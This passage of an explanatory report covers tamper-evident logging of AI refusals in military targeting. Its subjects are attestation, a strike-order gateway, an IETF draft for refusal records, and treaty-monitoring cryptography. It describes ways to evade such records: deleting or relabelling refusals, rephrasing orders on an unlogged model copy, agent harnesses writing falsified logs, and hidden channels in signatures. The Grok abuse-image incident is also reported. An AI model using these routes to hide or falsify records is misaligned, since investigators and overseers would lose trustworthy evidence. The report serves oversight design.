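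Apple also makes the phones, writes the server software and approves each release, so it is less independent of the party it checks than a browser maker is of a certificate authority. *PCC* (2024), a review by the security company Trail of Bits, warned that attestation would give users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys".

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a new append-only list of every Google machine in the service. For components that could leak users' data, attestation now depends on hardware from at least two independent vendors. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Google and Apple also made the software that manages these machines open source. Apple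 still has sole control over which software its devices accept. It planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

If military planning terminals worked like this, the army could not quietly replace September's model with October's, because the terminals would send target files to the new model only after somebody had logged it. But Private Cloud Compute deletes each request and reply as soon as it has answered, to protect users' privacy, so it would leave no record of a refusal. A planning system would have to log the replies as well as the software.

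### A gateway for strike orders

An army could enforce such a log with a gateway, a program between the strike list and the units that carry out the strikes. The gateway would reject any target that arrived without a receipt for the model's answer.

At 2:10 in the invented case, the planning model declines to list the building. Its software immediately sends a record of the request and reply to the log, and the log returns a receipt. At 3:10 the planner adds the building to the strike list anyway. The gateway checks the log's signature, the time of the entry and whether the request concerned this building. If the planner typed in the building without consulting the model, there is no receipt and the gateway rejects the addition.

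The gateway would also accept a receipt for a refusal, but only if a named officer signs an override. It would then log the override and pass the order on. The commander keeps the final decision, and an investigator can later find both the refusal and the name of the person who overrode it. This requires log entries that show whether the reply was a refusal, which a draft internet standard defines.

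If the gateway accepted only recommendations, planners would have a strong incentive to rephrase their requests until the model agreed. Some might do this even if overrides were allowed, to avoid signing one. The gateway should therefore search the log for earlier answers about the same building and require an override if any was a refusal. An ordinary Merkle proof doesn't help with this search, because it can show that an entry exists but can't rule out others. The gateway would have to read the entries or keep a reliable index by location. Matching exact coordinates would not be enough, since the planner could shift them by a few metres.

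A bigger weakness is that an army can reprogram its own gateway, whereas a certificate authority cannot reprogram Chrome. Chrome has a similar gap, because the administrator of an organisation's computers can switch off the logging check in some circumstances. Remote attestation could show whether the gateway was running the approved software. If the strike needed an ally's aircraft, the ally could provide a more independent check by running a second gateway that rejected targets without receipts.

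Building the check into the weapon would also stop commanders from bypassing the gateway by phone, if the weapon accepts targets only in digital form. But a fault in the check could then disable the weapon when a crew needed it.

### When the log is unavailable

Commanders would object that a unit under fire cannot wait for a log server to restart. Certificate authorities raised a milder version of this objection to Laurie and his colleagues' first plan, which was to include a full Merkle proof in each certificate. A log keeps copies in several places, and synchronising them during an outage could take hours or even days, a delay the authorities found unacceptable.

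The designers chose a faster receipt, a signed promise to add the entry within a fixed time. Signing takes less than a millisecond, although the log must first store the entry safely. If the entry never appears, the receipt is evidence that the keeper broke the promise. However, a bad certificate can stay out of public view for up to twice the promised time. With a limit of 24 hours, a strike could be over before the refusal appeared in the log. The entry would then come too late for an inspector who might have questioned the strike, though an investigator could still use it a year later.

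A browser already has the log's public key, so it can check a receipt without contacting the log. The gateway could do the same, so an outage would matter only if it happened while the model was answering. If the planner obtained a receipt at 2:10 and the log failed at 3:10, the gateway could still check the receipt, and so could an aircraft without a radio link.

Using several logs would make it rarer for the gateway to be unable to get receipts. Apple requires the logs it accepts to be available 99 per cent of the time, which allows each about 88 hours of downtime a year. If the gateway needed receipts from any two of three such logs, and the logs failed independently, it would be unable to get them for about 2.6 hours a year. In a war the failures would often not be independent, because jamming or a cut cable could block access to all three logs at once.

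Chrome stops enforcing the logging rule if it has gone 70 days without an updated list of logs. Apple devices do so after 60 days, according to an Apple engineer's answer in Tong's *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple’s CT Policy* (2026). This kind of automatic fallback would be dangerous in the gateway, because an operator could avoid the log by blocking updates until enforcement stopped.

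The gateway could instead have an emergency bypass that a named officer must invoke by signing a short statement of the reason. The gateway would then release that one order immediately. It would give each bypass the next number in a sequence, store the record locally and send a copy to the unit receiving the order. When the connection returned, it would upload the records to the main log. A missing number would then show that somebody had removed a record, and the unit's copy might still survive if the gateway were destroyed.

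Apple decided against emergency access to its servers, even for serious incidents. Cloud companies often give their engineers "break-glass" powers to repair a server during an outage, but Apple argues that it is extremely hard to limit what the engineers do while using them. Apple can manage without emergency access because a user whose request fails can usually wait. The army needs a bypass, but it can make it much narrower than an engineer's access by letting an officer release an order but not edit the log or change the gateway's software.

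The bypass should also expire. When Chrome was withdrawing trust from Symantec, it let organisations keep using the old certificates through a special setting that stopped working on 1 January 2019, according to Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018). The gateway could similarly close each bypass after an hour and require a new signature to continue. If officers used the bypass for a large share of orders, an inspector could see from the count that it had become routine.

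The planner might also fake an outage by unplugging the gateway's network cable at 3:05. The gateway could not tell this from a real failure, so it would allow the bypass and record the time. But if the witnesses had countersigned new roots at 3:04, 3:06 and 3:08, the investigator would know that the log was working and could ask why only this gateway had lost its connection.

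## The draft internet standard for recording AI refusals

A gateway that checks strike orders against a log needs entries that show whether the model refused. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a format for these entries. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit a draft, and it lapses after six months unless somebody renews it. Version 04, dated 24 October 2026, expires on 27 April 2027.

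No IETF working group has adopted the draft. Its only author is Tokachi Kamimura, who founded the VeritasChain Standards Organization in Japan. Kamimura knows of no implementation outside VeritasChain. VeritasChain has published a proof of concept for a related specification, but nobody has checked whether it conforms to the draft. No regulator, court or auditor has accepted a package of these records as evidence.

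### Origin in the Grok incident

The draft responds to an incident in January 2026 involving Grok, the chatbot from xAI, one of the companies whose models the Pentagon turned to after dropping Claude. Users of the social network X found they could make Grok undress people in photographs with a short typed request. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of Grok's posts, or at least 41 per cent, most likely contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated just over three million sexualised images, using a statistical model that also covered images of men and children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 images showed the sexual abuse of children.

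Kamimura writes that Grok's provider claimed its moderation was working during this time, and that outsiders could not check this. They could estimate how many images Grok had made because it posted them publicly, but they had no way to count the requests it had refused. An army would also keep its planning model's output secret, so an outside investigator would start with even less information than outsiders had with Grok.

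### How the draft records a refusal

The draft defines four types of entry. An ATTEMPT records that a request arrived, and the other three record its outcome. DENY means the system refused the request, GENERATE means it produced the content, and ERROR means it failed for a technical reason. Each ATTEMPT must have exactly one outcome entry, which includes the ATTEMPT's identifier.

The software must create the ATTEMPT before any safety evaluation begins. In the invented case, it would do so at 2:10, before the model or a filter examined the planner's request. If somebody later suppressed the DENY, the ATTEMPT would remain with no recorded outcome. The previous version of the draft said this rule prevents operators from logging only harmless requests. Version 04 says it makes the practice detectable, and only for requests that the software registered.

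An ATTEMPT contains a hash of the prompt, made with SHA-256 or a stronger algorithm, and can also contain hashes of images. The draft forbids storing the prompt itself so that the log does not become a collection of harmful material. An investigator who obtains the planner's request from another source can hash it and look for a match in the log.

The AI system signs each entry and should send it to an append-only log. The log follows SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), an architecture that the IETF published in June 2026. As in Certificate Transparency, the log returns a receipt proving that it includes the entry. A full refusal record consists of the signed ATTEMPT, the signed DENY and a receipt for each. The investigator checks the signatures and receipts, then confirms that the DENY refers to that ATTEMPT and is not timestamped earlier. Kamimura states that this shows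 only that the system logged a refusal, not that the refusal was correct or that the system produced no unrecorded output.

### Testing the completeness equation

The draft's main check compares the number of requests with the number of outcomes:

|ATTEMPT| = |GENERATE| + |DENY| + |ERROR|

The bars mean the number of entries of each type. The log's keeper does not enforce the equation, so an auditor has to check it.

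Suppose the planning model receives 100 requests in a night. It fulfils 97, refuses two and fails on one. If somebody removes only the DENY record about the building, the log has 100 requests and 99 outcomes, and the auditor can see which request has no outcome. If they also remove the matching ATTEMPT record, the log has 99 requests and 99 outcomes, so the totals match again.

| | Full log | After removing one refusal and its request |
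|---|---|---|
| Requests (ATTEMPT) | 100 | 99 |
| Fulfilled (GENERATE) | 97 | 97 |
| Refused (DENY) | 2 | 1 |
| Errors (ERROR) | 1 | 1 |
| Equation | 100 = 97 + 2 + 1 | 99 = 97 + 1 + 1 |
| Message gateway's own count | 100 | 100 |

Kamimura acknowledges this weakness and points out that the append-only log can expose such a removal, but only after the entries have reached the log. The draft suggests registering entries daily in its most basic setup and within seconds in its strictest. With daily registration, an administrator could have most of a day to remove the pair before anyone outside received a trace of it.

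The last row of the table shows a way to catch this. The message gateway is the program that carries every request from the planners' terminals to the model. If different people run it and it keeps its own count, an auditor can compare its 100 requests with the log's 99. A count does not show which request is missing, so the gateway should also store a hash of each one. The investigator could then find the hash with no matching ATTEMPT and check it against the planner's request.

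An administrator could also keep the ATTEMPT and relabel the refusal as an ERROR. The equation would still balance, as 100 = 97 + 1 + 2, and the message gateway's count would still match. The draft has an optional field for the hash of generated content but none for the text of a refusal. The message gateway would therefore have to hash the replies too, so that an investigator with a copy of the reply could show that the logged ERROR was a refusal.

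### Why signatures cannot prove completeness

Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that signatures and hash chains cannot replace a second record. Two possible nights with the planning model illustrate why. On the first, planners send 99 requests and the software logs them all. On the second, they send the same 99 and one more, which the model refuses and the software never logs. The log, its signatures, its hash chain and any hashes that outsiders have saved are identical on both nights. An auditor with only these records must therefore reach the same verdict for both. Calling the log complete would be wrong for the second night, so a reliable auditor cannot call it complete for either.

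The proof applies to records that the audited party writes itself. An auditor can tell the two nights apart using a record from an independent writer, if that writer is accurate and every request has to pass through it. A single unlogged request shows that a log is incomplete, but to show that it is complete, the auditor needs a second record that would have revealed any omission.

Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose AI agent sends emails. The agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments and passes every check, but the mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao leaves the question open until another record identifies the sender. The army's missing request could likewise be a technician's test, so the message gateway should record the user and terminal.

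*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for AI agents, lists completeness as a non-goal. In July, VeritasChain's *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) aimed for "provably complete audit trails" and suggested sequence numbers to reveal gaps. These show when someone has removed a numbered entry, but not when a request was never given a number. The October draft describes this limit more accurately.

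### Twenty-eight falsified logs

Zhao cites an experiment that tested the difference. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the programs that run AI agents and record what the agents do. They added a hash chain to the log of Aider, a programming agent, and made its harness write false entries. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs because the harness had computed the hashes from the false entries. A separate process had recorded the traffic between the harness and the model, and comparing its log with the harness's exposed the falsification in every run.

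This was an easy test, since the team had planted the falsehoods and knew what to look for. In a harder one, they fixed the comparison rules before making 84 new runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and did not wrongly flag any unaltered record. Reading the logs alone worked much worse. One AI examiner judged 7 of the 14 Aider logs with a missing reply to be unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones.

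The team also found that SWE-agent, another programming agent, lost refusals without any interference. Its harness accepts only one action per reply. When the model sent several, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single action, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason and a similar one, 19 of 28 records lacked actions that the model had requested. Software rejecting a badly formatted reply is much less serious than a model refusing an order, but the loss shows that a refusal can disappear from a record without anyone trying to hide it. None of the 16 agent frameworks the team examined kept a record that outsiders could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

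An outside log is little help if the party under investigation can rewrite it. Dai and colleagues compared their log with the model provider's copies of 708 exchanges, and all of them matched exactly. The Pentagon could not have made this comparison for Claude, because Anthropic cannot see what users type into the military version. An army would need another organization to run the message gateway or hold the gateway's hashes.

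Software can also give the model and the log the same false information. In another experiment, the team changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the harness's log. Their record of the traffic with the model also contained the false result. They caught the change only because they had separately recorded how each program ended, which exposed it in all 11 cases where a test had failed. Planning software could similarly remove the recent images of the painted yard before passing the request to the model. The log would then accurately record a misleading request, and an investigator would need the image archive's own record of what it had supplied.

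### Entries lost by accident

A log can lose entries when several programs write to it at once. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports a test in which 9.66 per cent of entries disappeared when two programs wrote to the same log. The loss rose to 21.93 per cent with four programs and 31.32 per cent with eight, and 12 lines came out broken. The software that read the log skipped broken lines without reporting them, so nobody would have noticed them without a separate check.

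The draft's equation would reveal only some of these losses. If eight planning terminals wrote to one file and each entry had an independent 31.32 per cent chance of being lost, about 43 per cent of requests would keep only one of their two entries, and an auditor could see that an entry was missing. Almost 10 per cent would lose both and leave no trace. An investigator who found so many gaps could not tell which were accidents, and somebody who had deleted a refusal could blame the software.

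Jing fixed the problem by making programs take turns. No entries were lost in any of the repeated tests, although each write took about 4.5 times as long.

A power failure can also erase a record, because computers often hold new data in temporary memory before saving it to disk. If the planning software shows the planner a refusal before saving the entry, a crash between the two steps erases the record, though the planner has already seen the refusal. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how waiting until the entry is safely on disk affects performance. With four parallel tasks on one computer, the typical delay rose from about 0.14 milliseconds to 16, and capacity fell from about 27,000 requests a second to 242. A targeting staff would not notice that delay or come close to 242 requests a second.

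Beshane's system stops if it cannot save an entry, so it never continues with a gap in the record. This protects the evidence, but a full disk could disable the planning model during a battle. An army would probably want the emergency bypass described for strike orders to apply here too, with the same signed reason and time limit.

### What a military record needs

The draft is for systems that generate content, and its suggested categories of refusal include sexual images, extreme violence and copyright infringement. It lets users add fields to an entry, but a military record would need many added fields and at least two new types of entry.

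| Question | What the draft provides | What a military record would need |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the order? | Optional hash of the requester's identity | Order number and the issuer's signature |
| What did the model receive? | Hash of the prompt, optional hashes of images | Hashes of every input, with encrypted originals |
| Which model answered? | Optional name | Hash of the full manifest |
| Why did it refuse? | Optional short reason | Hash of the reply, with its encrypted text |
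| Who overrode it, and why? | Optional yes-or-no field | Separate signed entry with name, time and reason |
| Did anyone rephrase the order? | Optional session identifier | Target identifier and links to earlier requests |
| Did anyone replace the model? | No field | Entry linking the old and new manifests |

The person who types a request may not be the person who gave the order. The planner might be carrying out a colonel's instruction to add every barracks in the district, so an identifier for the planner alone would lead the investigator to the wrong person. If the colonel signs the order and the planner's request includes the order's number, the record identifies both people.

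The model's stated reason for refusing matters because it shows what the planner knew at 2:10. The draft gives "Content policy violation detected" as an example of a reason and advises against quoting the prompt. That suits a request for abusive images, but in the invented case the reason is the painted yard, the separate entrance and the nine-year-old file, which all come from the prompt. *Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026) instead records the exact wording of each refusal. Its format is for staged attacks on the software that controls AI agents, not for live orders. The operator signs its own results, and they don't identify which version it tested, so this format would also need changes. Even the exact wording shows only the reason the model gave, which may not be what caused it to refuse.

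The record should also distinguish a refusal from a warning, the mildest response in Grimal and Pollard's design. Under the draft, a model that added the building to the list with a warning would produce a GENERATE, as if it had raised no concern. A separate label for warnings would make it harder for the planner to claim later that the model had only flagged an old file.

The draft's yes-or-no field for a human override is part of the DENY, and the draft defines it only as showing that a human reviewer was involved. The software should log the DENY soon after the model answers, but the planner doesn't override the refusal until an hour later. The override therefore needs its own entry, which refers to the DENY and includes the officer's signature and reason. It should not count as a second outcome, which the draft would treat as an error.

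A rephrased order has a different hash, so an investigator cannot find it by searching for the original order's hash. The draft's session identifier does not solve this, because it is optional and the planner can start a new session. The software should attach an identifier for the building to every request and automatically link each request to earlier ones about the same building. If planners had to add the links themselves, one who wanted to hide a refusal would leave them out.

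An operator who replaces the model after a refusal should have to log the old and new manifest hashes, the date, the reason and the name of whoever approved the change. The software could add a list of the old model's recent refusals. An investigator would then see that the army replaced the planning model three days after it refused to list the building, though the timing might be a coincidence. The investigator could also rerun the order on both versions.

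### The Defense AI Profile

*Building a Cryptographic Flight Recorder for Military AI* (Kamimura, 2026) describes VeritasChain's own proposal for military logs, the Defense AI Profile, which is a conceptual draft with sample code. The profile records the handling of a target from the first intelligence, through the AI's recommendation and the commander's decision, to the release of weapons and the damage assessment. It also records how long the commander's review took, so an investigator could find approvals that took only a few seconds.

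The profile has no entry for an AI refusing an order. Its completeness rule requires exactly one human decision, such as an approval or a rejection, for every strike the AI recommends. In the invented case, the model recommends nothing and the planner types the building in by hand. There are zero recommendations and zero decisions, so the rule is satisfied. The profile does have an entry for a human overriding the AI, but the rule does not count it.

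In the article's example, based on Minab, the AI recommends striking a compound 120 metres from a school, and a colonel rejects the recommendation after 70 seconds. Recording this is useful, but the example assumes that the human, rather than the AI, will object.

The sample code would also make an objection hard to express. Its options for a target's legal status are "military objective", "dual use" and "uncertain", with none for a civilian building. It marks every recommended strike as complying with the rules of engagement. By default, it also records that a commander who approves a strike has reviewed the estimate of civilian harm. These may be shortcuts in a demonstration, but an army that copied them would produce signed records of checks that nobody had made.

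The code uses a shared secret as a placeholder for signatures, so anyone who can check an entry can also forge one. Kamimura tells developers to replace the placeholder before using the code.

The two proposals would be more useful together. An army could add the refusal draft's DENY to the Defense AI Profile and require a human decision after each DENY. The log would then need an entry showing whether an officer accepted or overrode the 2:10 refusal, and a missing entry would be visible.

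### Orders put to a second model

None of this covers a model that keeps no log, such as another company's model on a laptop. If the planner used one at 2:30, the log would still contain one request and one refusal, and the message gateway's count would still match. Kamimura says the draft cannot detect a system that bypasses logging entirely.

The planner would do better to try different wordings on a spare copy of the army's own model until one worked, then send only that wording to the logged model. The official record would show a single request and a recommendation, with no sign that the model had ever objected. The army could prevent this only by controlling copies of the model. It could encrypt the weights and release the key only to enclaves running software that logs every request, although the hardware attacks described earlier would weaken that protection.

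Comparing the log with the strike list, as the gateway for strike orders does, would reveal a building that the planner added because of the laptop's answer, since that building would have neither a logged recommendation nor a signed override. The investigator would not learn that the laptop existed, but could ask the planner why the building was on the list. The comparison would not catch a planner who rehearsed the wording on a spare copy, because the logged recommendation would be genuine.

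### Platforms out of contact or destroyed

A drone without a radio link may have to keep its log on board for hours, and it may never return. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system for screening the genetic designs that AI agents produce, notes that a hash chain remains valid if somebody cuts off its end. For example, if a drone's log has 400 entries and the refusal is entry 390, somebody could delete the last 20 entries and the log would still pass every check. To detect the cut, a separate party needs the latest hash and the number of entries from before it was made.

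The more often the drone sends the hash and the count, the less of the log can disappear. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots controlled by language models, suggests sending them after every privileged action in high-risk use. They take up about 40 bytes, so the drone could add them to messages it already sends. When it has to stay silent to avoid detection, it could pass them to another aircraft over a short-range link. If it can't do that either, whoever controls the drone could rewrite the log before uploading it, and the army would depend on a sealed chip with a counter that rises by exactly one for each entry.

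The hash and count show that entries are missing but do not preserve their contents. If an enemy shoots the drone down, the recorded reasons for a refusal are lost unless the drone also sent a copy of the entry. A full entry is longer than a hash, but text compresses well, and the drone could send refusals before routine entries.

If a drone is destroyed just after logging an order, its last ATTEMPT has no outcome, and the log looks the same as if somebody had deleted a refusal. The unit should therefore promptly report the loss in a signed entry that includes the last hash it received from the drone. If many orders lacked outcomes but the unit had lost few drones, an inspector would have good reason to investigate further.

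### What hashed entries can reveal

Hashed requests can be guessed in the same way as short manifest entries. If planners use a standard form such as "add facility 4471 to the strike list", an ordinary laptop can hash a million versions with different numbers in about a second and see which ones match. An enemy who buys the same commercial satellite image as the army can also hash the file and learn from a match that the army is studying that place.

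Kamimura warns about guessing attacks and suggests restricting access, rate-limiting queries and deleting old entries. A rate limit does not help once an enemy has a copy of the entries, and deletion could destroy the evidence before an inquiry starts. Adding a long random number before hashing, as with the manifest, works better. The message gateway would need the same number for its hashes to match the log's. An outside body should also hold an encrypted copy of the number, because otherwise the army could delete it and make the refusal impossible to verify.

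Times and totals can reveal plans even if nobody can guess the content. A jump in requests at two in the morning could warn an enemy of an attack, and a run of refusals might suggest that the targets are close to civilians. Kamimura lists activity patterns among the draft's risks, but the Defense AI Profile includes some of the same information in its "unclassified" proofs, which are intended for bodies such as the Red Cross. These proofs disclose the number of entries, the start and end times, and the number of strikes the AI recommended. They also include a plain hash of the operation's name, so anyone with a list of likely names could identify the operation.

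Dummy entries could hide the totals, but they would also have to pass through the message gateway so that its count still matched the log. Instead of sending outsiders a hash for each request, the army could send one every ten minutes, even when nothing had happened, so that an enemy would learn nothing from the timing. But an administrator would then have up to ten minutes to remove a refusal before any outsider held a hash that covered it.

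## Treaty-monitoring sensors and the question of who holds the keys

For outsiders to check an army's refusal log, the army has to trust them with part of its security, and they have to trust equipment inside the army's buildings. Engineers working on nuclear test bans faced the same problem in the 1970s. Gustavus Simmons, who headed the mathematics department at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, spent years looking for a design that neither side could abuse.

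### A seismometer on foreign soil

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground, so a nearby seismometer can detect it even if the country responsible says nothing. *The Use of Public Key Cryptography in Communication System Design* (Adleman and Rivest, 1978) describes a proposal to bury American seismometers in Soviet soil, presumably in exchange for Soviet ones in American soil. Here, the monitor is the country that reads a seismometer, and the host is the country where it is buried.

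The monitor has to know that the data are genuine, because the host controls the ground and the cable and could replace the record of an explosion with one from a quiet day. The host has to know that the instrument sends only seismic readings, since a sealed foreign box could also be used for spying. If the monitor announces an explosion and the host calls the record a forgery, a third party such as a neutral government needs a way to tell which is right.

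Suppose the instrument and the monitor share one secret key. The instrument adds a known pattern to each reading and encrypts the two together. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example with a 48-bit reading and a pattern of 16 zeros. A host who alters the encrypted message without the key has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of producing something that decrypts to a reading followed by 16 zeros. The monitor is therefore fairly safe from altered readings, but the host cannot read what is leaving its territory.

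Under one proposed compromise, the monitor would give the host the key at the end of each month and switch to a new one. The host would record the encrypted messages and check them once it had the key. According to Adleman and Rivest, a month's delay was apparently unacceptable, and exchanging keys more often created other risks. Simmons explains that no system with a single key can avoid the delay, because a host with the key could encrypt false readings as well as decrypt real ones. The old messages would not help a neutral judge either, since after each handover either country could have made any message from that month.

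Public-key cryptography, which was two years old in 1978, lets the host read the instrument's messages without being able to forge them. The instrument encodes its readings with a secret key, and the host receives a different key that can only decode them. The host can therefore read each message before letting it out. This scheme is in effect a digital signature, and it removes the month's delay.

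The neutral judge still can't be sure a reading is genuine, because the monitor built the instrument and may have kept a copy of the secret key, which would let it forge readings of an explosion. Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, solved this by chaining authentication systems from different parties. In a simple version, the host, the monitor and a neutral state each put a signing device in the station, and a reading counts only if it carries all three signatures. Each party needs to trust only the device it supplied, because a forgery would require all three to cooperate.

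The chain also prevents a party from discrediting a record it regrets by leaking its key on purpose. If there were only one key, the party could then argue that anyone might have forged the record. If one of three keys leaks, a forger still needs the other two. An army that held the only key to its refusal log could cast doubt on an inconvenient entry in the same way, unless outsiders had already received a dated hash of that entry.

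### The hidden channel in signatures

While working on another treaty plan, Simmons discovered that a signature can carry a secret message. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Each silo would send a signed answer. ScienceBlogs (2018), drawing on an earlier account by Simmons, adds that trucks would have moved 100 missiles and some dummy loads among the silos, and that the Soviets would have built the module that signed the answers.

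Simmons realised that the Soviet module could hide information about a silo's location in its signatures. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000. The method he first found could hide only a couple of bits, so the module would have needed several answers to reveal a location. According to ScienceBlogs, the National Security Agency (NSA) accepted that the method worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent, and the United States dropped the plan because of its cost. A reader of the blog doubted some of the history because the plan is linked to the SALT II treaty, which did not require cuts in Minuteman missiles. Simmons may have confused the Minuteman with the newer MX, but the method does not depend on the type of missile.

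His simplest example uses two secret keys that match the same public key. The device signs with one key to send a hidden 0 and with the other to send a hidden 1. The host decodes either version into the same correct reading and sees nothing wrong. The monitor knows both secret keys and can tell which one the device used.

Many modern signature schemes leave room for much longer messages, because they use a new random number for each signature and the person checking the signature cannot tell how the device chose it. Simmons demonstrated this with a scheme by Taher ElGamal. Everyone knows a prime number p, a base w and the public key k = w^u, where u is the private key. To sign a reading m, the device picks a random number r and computes x and y from

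x = w^r (mod p)

m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

The signature is the pair (x, y), which anyone can check by testing whether k^x · x^y equals w^m (mod p). Here "mod p" means comparing only the remainders after division by p.

With p = 23, w = 5 and u = 7, the public key k is 17. The reading is 21, and the device smuggles out the number 3 by using it as its "random" number r. Then x is 10, the remainder when 5³ = 125 is divided by 23. The device chooses y = 13, because 7 × 10 + 3 × 13 = 109, which leaves 21, the reading, when divided by 22. The host computes 17^10 × 10^13 and 5^21, finds that both leave 14 when divided by 23, and accepts the signature. The monitor, who knows that u is 7, solves for the r that makes 70 + 13r leave 21 when divided by 22, and finds 3.

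Real systems use numbers with dozens or hundreds of digits, and by 1998 Simmons estimated that each signature could hide a couple of hundred bits. About 49 bits can specify any point on the earth's surface to within a metre, so one signature could hide four target locations. ECDSA, the common algorithm for signing models, has the same weakness. Only somebody with the private key can read the hidden message, so the main danger is a signing device whose maker kept a copy of the key.

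An army has a sound reason to object if an inspector, a vendor or an ally wants to put its own signing chip in a targeting centre. The chip could hide coordinates in every receipt that leaves the building, and the army's technicians could examine the receipts for years without noticing.

Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed making the host an active participant instead of a passive reader. In his signature scheme, the device chooses a random number and sends the host a locked version, which the device cannot change later. The host replies with its own random number. The device has to combine the two, and the host checks that it did. Neither side can control the result, so the device cannot use it to carry a message. Desmedt named treaty verification as an application, with the host country as the active participant, but he considered the signature scheme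 less practical than a related method for authenticating a message only once.

A simpler remedy is a signature scheme with only one valid signature for each message, as in some forms of RSA, because the device then has no random number to choose. Neither remedy blocks every hidden channel. Desmedt noted that a device can also signal through small variations in timing, and a public key can contain a short hidden message. An army could remove the timing variations by having its own computer release each signature on a fixed schedule.

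### The test-ban network today

Countries built a monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a Sandia National Laboratories paper, recommended public-key signatures for a treaty with many members. Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how the network uses them. A security token at each station generates the station's private key, so the key doesn't have to be sent there. The station sends its public key through the treaty's secretariat to a certificate authority. It then signs its data with ECDSA, and the international and national data centres check the signatures. If a signature fails, the international centre does not use the data to detect events.

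The secretariat also authorises the most important commands to a station, such as calibrating an instrument or changing a key, and the station must authenticate every remote command. A switch reports if somebody opens the equipment cabinet. An army could copy most of this for a planning server, with an outside body certifying the public key.

Whoever certifies the keys still has a lot of power, because a dishonest secretariat could certify a key that no station had made and sign false data with it. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996) also identified the international data centre as a potential single point of failure. National centres reduce that risk by checking the signatures themselves.

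The network has a second defence that a refusal log lacks, because analysts compare each station's signals with those from the other stations. A large explosion reaches seismometers in many countries, while a model's refusal reaches one server and perhaps one screen. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* makes a related point about weapons inspection. Inspectors under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles used neutron readings to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage, but a model's weights give off no signal that shows what the model will do.

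Arms-control engineers still start from the requirement that host and monitor both trust the same equipment, as MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) put it in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* applies this requirement to AI, including to rules that only approved models may run. The host commits to records of its computers' work in advance, and the monitor checks a random sample. This finds widespread cheating efficiently. If an army altered 100 of 10,000 records and the monitor checked 500, the monitor would almost certainly find at least one altered record. If the army altered only the record of the refused building, the chance of finding it would be 5 per cent.

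### Five separate powers

In the planner's case, the army is the host, an outside inspector is the monitor, and a court is the neutral judge. "Holding the keys" to such a system can mean any of five powers, and one body need not hold them all.

| Power | How a holder could abuse it | What a holder could block |
|---|---|---|
| Signing models | Pass off an altered model as the tested one | A security fix |
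| Vouching for hardware | Certify a program that imitates a real chip | Attestation from genuine servers |
| Signing the log | Show different readers different versions | Receipts for new entries |
| Reading sealed entries | Leak targets | An inquiry's access to the refusal |
| Approving a replacement model | Admit a model that refuses less | The removal of a model that refuses |

Sealed entries are the encrypted originals of the requests and replies that the log records only as hashes. Someone with the decryption key can read them but cannot use the key to forge anything. Losing the key would destroy the evidence as surely as deleting the log.

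Suppose each log entry includes a signed report from the server's hardware. If one body keeps the log and another controls the signing of these reports, each can check the other. A log keeper who wanted to invent a refusal would also need a false hardware report, and someone who could produce one would still need the log keeper to accept it with a plausible timestamp. A body with both powers could invent the whole event.

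Of the five powers, only the power to approve a replacement model can prevent an override, and only if the override needs a different model. The other four produce evidence, protect it or give access to it. Withholding receipts might hold up a strike order at the gateway, but it would also hold up every other order, and commanders would use the emergency bypass. A body that must approve each new model can keep September's model in service even if the army would prefer October's, but it cannot stop the planner from adding the building to the list by hand.

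Approval also has to be technically binding, because army technicians could ignore the approver if they could load any file. The approver would need to hold a key without which the server cannot decrypt a new model's weights, and the server's hardware would have to enforce the rule.

### The operating command

If the operating command held every key, it could log a recommendation the model never made, omit a refusal it did make, withhold the sealed text from an inquiry, and approve a new model the next day.

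Commanders still have a serious case for holding the keys. They answer for the operation, they can react within minutes, and each additional key holder is one more person an enemy could bribe or hack. They also know things an outsider may not, such as that a faulty update has caused the model to start refusing genuine military targets.

Armed forces already separate making keys from using them. *The Practice of Authentication* (Simmons, 1986) describes a common American procedure in which the NSA produced matching sealed packets, each containing a short random sequence. To authenticate a message, the sender opened a packet, added the sequence to the message and encrypted both. The receiver then opened the matching packet and compared the sequences. A packet showed whether anyone had opened it early. With a 20-bit sequence, an enemy would have had about one chance in a million of guessing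 correctly.

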